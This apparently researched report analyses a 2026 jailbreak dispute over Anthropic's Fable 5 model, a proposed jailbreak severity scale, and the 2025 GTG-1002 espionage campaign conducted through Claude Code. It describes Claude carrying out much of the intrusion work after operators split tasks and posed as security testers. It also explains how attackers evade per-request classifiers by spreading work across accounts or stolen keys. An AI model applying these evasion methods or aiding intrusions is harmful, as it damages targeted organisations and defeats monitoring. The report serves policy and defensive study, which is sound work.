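David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, gave its account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of requests.

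A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, and said officials had offered only verbal evidence of it. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop every developer from releasing new frontier models.

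The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggested. Anthropic could not have retrained, tested and deployed a classifier in 90 minutes, and it announced the eventual fix 18 days later. The only immediate step it could take was to suspend the model, and its own side agrees that officials demanded this and that it argued with them instead. Sacks's account is therefore plausible with regard to the withdrawal, but only the administration's word supports his claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw.

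Anthropic's complaint about missing details is also only partly convincing. The letter contained no details, but by that evening the company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had already shared a copy with Moussouris. It therefore knew what the technique did, but apparently not why officials considered the result a national security threat or what change would satisfy them.

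Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that defenders need models to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and that no developer could remove this ability without making its model worse for defence. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. About 100 people had signed it by June 15, including staff of Google, Nvidia and Adobe. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

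The letter shows that many security professionals objected to the order, but it is weak evidence about the paper. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read the paper and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Her account is better evidence, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. That choice may also have made the dispute worse. A later article by Kahn (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

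Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. In a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

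During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It reports that many could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It says those three also reproduced the exploit demonstration, as did the other five models it names: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

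If this is right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing beyond what other available tools already allowed. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. In that case, withdrawing Fable 5 would not have stopped anyone from getting the same code elsewhere.

The test provides much less evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Some of the vulnerabilities were already in public catalogues, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Every model passed, so the test was too easy to reveal differences between them. Fable 5 might have done far better than Haiku 4.5 on a large, unfamiliar program. Anthropic also has not published how many attempts each model needed or how much help it received.

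In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Amazon had not claimed that anyone could. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations of single flaws into complete attacks that run without human help.

Anthropic measured what Amazon's technique had produced, while the administration seems to have worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed more completely. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none was as capable as Mythos. The worry is reasonable, since only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, but the Amazon report contains little evidence that such a failure was close.

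Anthropic could also have looked for other people using the technique. It had started keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been public for less than four days. Anthropic did not report the result of any such search in its June 12 statement or its June 30 post, though the result would have been useful given the suspicion about a Chinese group.

### The safety margin and the three kinds of jailbreak

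Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on which requests its classifiers block. The company wants to stop clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could help either an attacker or a defender. A classifier set to block only these would miss some of them, because it makes mistakes on borderline requests. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests outside these two groups as well, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

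| Type of request | Example | Classifiers' intended response | Jailbreak that unblocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Everyday programming | Allow | None needed |
| Safety margin | Routine defensive security work | Block | Minor |
| Ambiguous | Finding security vulnerabilities | Block | Minor, in some cases |
| Clearly harmful | Building a chain of exploits | Block | Narrow harmful if it unblocks one specific behaviour; universal if it unblocks a whole class |

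Anthropic usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because each one lets an attacker do only one kind of thing. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, but it had seen none for Fable 5 by June 30 and considered all the reported jailbreaks minor.

Anthropic's classification of the Amazon technique is a little generous. The company describes the behaviour as routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but it also gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and Amazon's researchers had got the model to find them. The technique still counts as minor under Anthropic's definition, which allows for some ambiguous requests. That makes "minor" a broad category, and the developer decides what belongs in it. Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale in the same post, partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to settle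 such questions.

### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend after the order. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled.

Anthropic eventually worked with the government on a much more modest fix, a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier fails to block under 1% of cases, and that in those the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, as before.

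In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration. Someone who triggers the new classifier may therefore get equivalent help from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, unless its own safeguards intervene. The change probably did little to reduce the risk from the tasks in Amazon's report, but it does make it harder to use this technique as a first step towards Fable 5's stronger abilities.

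The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's post, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this account includes no test results. The judgement on the old safeguards is notable because the Commerce Department had just restricted the model.

The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services on July 1, with access through outside cloud platforms to follow. Other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

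Lutnick attached terms. DW, drawing on a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, and to cooperate with the government. The company's own post is more specific. It promised to:

- give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before release;
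- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- send the government its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help to write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

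Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

The promise to notify officials addresses the most obvious failure in June, when the government heard about a jailbreak from an investor rather than the developer. As written, the promise is hard to enforce because Anthropic did not define a "significant" jailbreak or set a deadline. Anthropic also described the Amazon technique as minor, so a similar finding might not qualify. Still, the company has a strong incentive to report even when it is unsure whether a finding qualifies. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models.

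### Blocked requests after the return

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier would flag. Moussouris, who had predicted that more would be flagged, complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, so they would be left with the weaker fallback model while attackers used foreign models. She also thought other American developers would tighten their safeguards to avoid similar orders.

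The first large reduction in false positives came in biology, where Fable 5 had launched with almost every query blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August 7 update cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. It did not reduce false positives for programmers.

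Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It estimated that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that these interruptions had been a major complaint among developers. The founder of one company told Axios that they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

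The 60% figure counts all interventions, so it cannot by itself distinguish fewer mistakes from more doubtful requests being let through. The comparison is with "previous" safeguards, so Anthropic may merely have undone the tightening of July. However, Anthropic says elsewhere that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, before the Amazon report. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to interrupt users than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

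## The proposed severity scale for jailbreaks

During the June dispute, Anthropic called Amazon's technique minor, while the administration treated it as a threat to national security. They had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. On June 30 Anthropic outlined one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A few days later it published a fuller version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic describes this as an early draft, meant mainly to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risk in the same terms.

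Such a scale is useful because some jailbreaks will probably always get through. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response.

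### The four axes and five levels

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause real harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
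| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

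Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, whereas ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes a very practised prompter to operate but saves an expert hacker weeks of work would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because if only a few of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker is still supplying much of the expertise.

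The assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, "Informational", and the assessment ends. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, taken from common tutorials, as CJS-0.

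Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. A technique that is twice as useful as another and available to twice as many attackers would then be about four times as dangerous, though Anthropic does not claim this precision. A plain sum would also give points to a public, effortless jailbreak that offered attackers nothing new, but the rule about zero capability gain prevents this.

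A sum can also hide an extreme score. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first could be a secret method that produces one devastating exploit, while the second could be a mild nuisance.

Anthropic's remedy is to treat the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors can raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

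- the output is severe enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable;
- the jailbreak exploits something fundamental to the model that will take a long time to fix;
- the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used by Java applications worldwide. The flaw came to light in December 2021, and NIST gave it the maximum severity score of 10 (Beraud, 2024, *Log4Shell*).

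Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have helped an attacker a great deal then and received a much higher rating. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the same output provides no capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

This is a sensible way to measure how much the output helps an attacker, but it can mislead an assessor about the technique. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell might also get it to find an unknown flaw. To rule that out, the assessor would have to try the technique on unfamiliar software, where a strong model could do better than the alternatives.

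### Applying the scale to the Amazon report

The draft rules and Anthropic's comparison test imply a rating of CJS-0 for the technique in Amazon's report, though this is an inference, not an official rating. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model in the test reproduced the exploit demonstration. The technique therefore gave the attacker no added capability, and under the rules the scoring stops at that point.

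The inference is only as good as the test, which covered the outputs in the report and not what else the technique might have unblocked. A sceptic could reasonably give capability gain a 1 for that reason, and the other axes would then count:

- **Breadth** would be above zero, since the technique worked on several vulnerabilities, but probably still low, since it unblocked only one kind of work.
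- **Ease of weaponization** would also be fairly low. Katie Moussouris, whose account Willison (2026) quotes, described a "multistep and manual process" for turning the output into test scripts.
- **Discoverability** would have changed within days. It was 0 while Amazon and Anthropic kept the technique confidential, but Moussouris then described the approach publicly while arguing against the export controls, which would push the score towards the maximum.

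The July post also changed how Anthropic classifies vulnerability finding, which it had called ambiguous in June. It now rates finding a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can also find it, and high-risk if they cannot. This supports its view that most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was minor. But Anthropic rates developing exploits as high-risk without any such exception, and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report therefore looks like something Fable 5 should have refused, even though it gave attackers nothing new.

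The government responded to this probable CJS-0 with export controls that cut off every customer's access to the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a more gradual response. The government could first have the developer patch the jailbreak, then require broader corrections to the safeguards, then limit access to users with verified identities, and cut off public access only when the risk is high enough. Under this approach, Amazon's technique would have justified a patch at most.

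But an agreed scale might not have prevented the order. A rating for a single jailbreak would not have addressed officials' wider worries about foreign access and a more complete failure of the safeguards. CNAS also writes that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon. Anthropic's comparison test covered only Amazon's report, so a CJS-0 rating for that report would not have shown how severe the other jailbreaks were.

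### Comparison with scores for software flaws

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and gives vendors, customers and regulators a common reference point. Unlike a CVSS score, a CJS rating depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do. Log4Shell still scores 10 on CVSS because a server running the faulty code is as exposed as it was in 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell is rated CJS-0 because attackers no longer need the model to find it.

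CVSS also shows how people can misuse a severity score. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies for years set patching deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to patch by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that takes more context into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

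CJS partly accounts for how likely an attack is, through discoverability and ease of weaponization, but it has no axis for whether attackers are actually using a jailbreak. An assessor could treat active use as a reason to raise the level, but Anthropic doesn't list it as one. Developers can often check for active use in their own logs, so leaving it out seems like a missed opportunity.

Resilient Cyber mainly criticises the four axes for ignoring where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters far more for a model that controls a company's production systems than for a customer-service chatbot. This is a good reason for companies that use AI agents to do their own assessments. It is a weaker objection to a scale for governments and developers, who mostly want to know whether someone can use the model to attack others.

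### Who assigns the score

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to grade them leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release, so he has seen this more closely than most researchers.

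Anthropic partly addresses this with a rule against lowering a calculated level. The rule would stop a company from overriding a result it dislikes, but not from choosing low scores in the first place. A company could do this most easily on capability gain, since a zero there makes the other axes irrelevant. That axis also depends most on the developer's choice of test. In June, Anthropic chose which rival models to compare and tested them only on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

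Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that had reached version 0.8 and also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency.

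CNAS would give the job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models, rate them and decide what to publish. Their rating would have four axes of its own:

- universality, meaning how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on;
- depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself;
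- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the output is and whether people could get it elsewhere;
- diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Depth is the clearest addition to Anthropic's list. CNAS notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 describes how the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The extended version is much more useful to a real attacker. CJS could capture this difference only indirectly, through capability gain or ease of weaponization.

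The AISI example also shows a weakness in the discoverability axis. Anthropic's wording allows a score of 0 if a technique takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that AISI found in hours could therefore score 0 because AISI kept it confidential, although another skilled team might find it just as quickly. The middle step Mitchell describes, for techniques that standard red teaming would uncover, would fit such a jailbreak better.

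A government assessor would be more independent of the developer but would have interests of its own. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls in June. If a company and an agency scored each jailbreak separately and published both results, readers could at least see where they disagreed.

Outsiders can also test safeguards without the developer's cooperation. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. These estimates cover a product's safeguards as a whole, so they complement a rating for individual jailbreaks but cannot replace one.

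### The moving baseline and combined findings

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak's rating should fall as other tools improve. Anthropic intends this, and CNAS's "unlocks" axis works in a similar way. Assessors may not use their discretion to lower a level, but a new assessment against better tools can still produce a lower one, as in the Log4Shell example. Because ratings can change in this way, they are of little use without a date.

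The approach can produce low ratings even when the overall risk is high, if several companies have weak safeguards. An attacker who can jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 already has access to whatever that model can do. If assessors include this access in the baseline, a jailbreak of a similar model gains the attacker little and gets a low rating. Each company could then correctly call its own jailbreaks minor. CJS is suited to deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a falling rating does not mean that attackers have become less dangerous.

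Several jailbreaks with low ratings could also be serious in combination. An attacker might use one to find flaws, another to write exploits and a third to hide the intrusion. Anthropic's draft allows assessors to raise a level for this reason, but they can only do so if they know about all the jailbreaks involved. A company that doesn't revisit its CJS-0 reports would miss the connection, and no company can see reports that went only to its competitors. CNAS's central intake would handle this better if companies and researchers sent their findings to it.

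### Harms outside computer security

CJS covers only hacking. Anthropic could not extend it to biological or chemical weapons without changing its criteria, because a high score for capability gain requires output that is useful to experts and not only to novices. A large part of the worry about weapons of mass destruction is that a model could give a novice what experts already know, and a jailbreak that allowed this might score low under the hacking criteria.

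An older scoring system covers more subjects. 0DIN, an AI security group, publishes the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, or JEF, which Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes as covering illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. The score runs from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

*V* is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* the average fidelity, a measure of how much prohibited content the model produces. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score of 6.95 to an example technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity.

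JEF gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a technique affects, which CJS does not score directly. This would help in rating jailbreaks that work on several companies' products. But JEF has no term for whether an attacker could get the same material elsewhere. CJS is better on that point, since a jailbreak that makes every model reproduce a public tutorial is widespread but not very dangerous.

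### Reporting jailbreaks and the promised response

Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme alongside the framework, where security researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. Neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions a reward, unlike its announcements of the earlier bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

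Anthropic also plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. That threshold is very high, and any company would presumably act at once in such a case. The posts give no deadlines for confirming a report or for fixing jailbreaks at the lower levels, where most findings are likely to fall. Anthropic's policy for flaws that its models find in other companies' software does set deadlines, measured in days.

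### Developments since July

No developer or government appears to have published a CJS level for a newly reported jailbreak. But an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took up the idea in November 2026 and proposed a CVSS-style rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easily it can be used.

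Those three criteria closely resemble Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, which suggests, but does not prove, that the Forum built on the July draft. A common system from the Forum would reduce the risk that each company invents its own scale. It would do less to answer the complaint about self-grading, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models people jailbreak.

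## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group that was using a jailbreak to spy on companies and governments. The group worked through Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model run commands and other software as well as write text. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

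### What the group did

Almost everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

The group had built software that divided each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses in the target's network, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take.

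The operators disguised their purpose by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also kept each job small enough to look like routine technical work and never gave Claude the whole plan. Anthropic called this a jailbreak. It would meet even the narrow definition that the company applied to Pliny's screenshots seven months later, because Claude gave real help with a sophisticated attack.

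Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. Anthropic's shorter account, published on November 13, adds that people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It is not clear what the 80–90% measures. In one example from the full report, Claude works for one to four hours and a person then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so the human share of the time would be about 1% to 14%. Neither figure clearly includes the effort of building the software that directed Claude, which may have been the most skilled part of the operation.

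Anthropic also corrected its shorter account a day after publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, when it meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Claude's results included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic considers this unreliability a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

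### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic investigated for ten days after it noticed the activity. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and worked with authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. The company did not say how many accounts it banned, how many organisations it notified or how quickly it notified them.

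Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking, began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early, and started developing ways to investigate large operations with many parts. It published the case about two months after detecting the campaign. Anthropic has not released tests of the new detection methods, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner those methods would have caught the group. It also did not say when the campaign began, so it is impossible to judge how long detection took.

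Anthropic has not explained exactly what alerted it to the campaign. It wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the trigger was a pattern across many requests rather than a single request.

### Why a filter on single requests is not enough

A classifier that assesses one request at a time was poorly suited to catching this group, because each request could pass for a security tester's work. Even a classifier that could distinguish the two would have trouble, because malicious requests are so rare.

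Suppose, for illustration, that a developer receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- false alarms: 0.005 × 99,999,000 ≈ 500,000

Only about one alarm in 530 is real, and reviewing each alarm for one minute would take more than 8,000 hours. A more precise filter helps but doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers for weapons questions refused about 0.05% of live traffic, and even a false-alarm rate that low would produce some 50,000 false alarms here.

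The developer can do much better by adding up the flags on each account. An account that sends 200 harmless requests will collect one flag on average, while one that sends 200 malicious requests will collect about 190. If reviewers look only at accounts with at least ten flags, they will find nearly every malicious account of this size. About one in 11 million harmless accounts of this size would reach ten flags by chance. If all the traffic came from such accounts, there would be 500,000 of them, and reviewers would probably see no false alarms.

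This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, so that one wrong flag on an account does not make another more likely. Real mistakes tend to cluster. A professional security tester sends many requests that resemble an attacker's, and might easily collect 40 flags out of 200. Missed attacks cluster too, because a cover story that gets one request past the filter will probably work on the next. If a cover story cut the filter's catch rate from 95% to 2%, 200 malicious requests would produce only four flags, and the account would stay below the threshold.

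Attackers can also split their work across accounts or hide it in someone else's traffic. The table uses the same error rates as before.

| Traffic on one account | Expected flags | Expected flags if all of it were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 200 malicious requests | 190 | 1 |
| 1 malicious request among 199 harmless ones | 1.9 | 1 |
| 200 malicious requests among 1 million harmless ones | 5,190 | 5,001 |

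The second row describes an attacker who spreads 200 malicious requests over 200 accounts. These accounts would not stand out, because about a quarter of entirely harmless accounts of that size would have two or more flags. The third row could describe a busy company's stolen API key. A 4% rise in flags would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the company's traffic.

Both methods are in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes China-linked groups that used publicly available software to pool accounts from several AI companies, or tried to automate opening and cancelling paid accounts. A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic caught in spring 2026 rotated stolen keys to blend in with the activity of the keys' owners.

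A developer can group accounts that seem to belong together and count their flags as if they came from one account. Google recommends looking at the network infrastructure behind the pooling services. Grouping introduces new errors, since unrelated customers may share a network or a reseller.

### Scoring whole accounts

Counting flags treats every flagged request alike, but some say far more about an attacker than others. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, described a richer score that Anthropic developed after the espionage case. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

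- up to 35 points for the actor, including clear malicious intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection;
- up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically;
- up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

The researchers applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it had used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk actors had each used about as many, and several low-risk actors had used more. GTG-1002 differed in that Claude linked the techniques into a continuous operation and chose many of the next steps itself. Anthropic is therefore developing signals to detect long chains of autonomous action, which a count of suspicious techniques would miss.

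The study also found that actors who asked Claude for help inside a network they had already entered scored about ten points above average. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another in this way. A developer with few investigators could sensibly look at those accounts first.

The score of 100 is limited evidence for early detection because Anthropic calculated it after a full investigation, when it already knew about the victims and the stolen data. The 832 accounts were only those that Anthropic had caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so the study can't show how many attackers escaped notice. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

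### What outsiders could check

Many security specialists were unhappy with the November report because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as an attacker's network addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* called them the main omission. BleepingComputer quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "marketing guff". It also asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

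The criticism seems fair. An organisation that suspected it was among the 30 targets, but had not heard from Anthropic, could do little with the report. Anthropic may have had reasons to hold details back, such as protecting victims or an official investigation, but it gave none in the report. Indicators would have been less useful than usual, because the group relied mostly on open-source testing tools that legitimate testers also use, but the addresses of its servers would still have helped.

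Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about how autonomous the attack was. Indicators would not have settled the question, because a victim's records might show that an intruder worked very fast, but only Anthropic's logs can show how much of the work Claude did without instructions. An outside investigator with access to those logs could have checked Anthropic's estimate.

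There is little independent confirmation of the campaign. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in its public catalogue of attacks, closely follows Anthropic's account, but is slightly more cautious in attributing the campaign to a "likely" Chinese group.

Anthropic's later publications address part of the criticism. Guru and colleagues explain in more detail how the group got from a public web server into a victim's cloud network, and report that a person directed the final copying of data. These details help defenders understand the attack, but the study still doesn't give them addresses or files to look for.

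The change is clearer in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes indicators for several groups. Anthropic also describes Russian-speaking spies who attacked hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Outsiders can compare this case with Microsoft's own report on the method, which Anthropic notes was published in July. GTG-1002 has no comparable second account.

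### The misuse reports of other developers

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish reports on how attackers use AI. These are voluntary, and each company decides what to include.

OpenAI has reported regularly since February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Many of its cases concern scams and propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It describes what the operators asked for and what the model refused to write, reproduces some of the resulting posts on X, and concludes that hardly anyone engaged with them. Readers can check more of this than of the espionage case, because propaganda has to be public to have any effect. But they can't tell how fast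 OpenAI acted, because the report does not date the bans.

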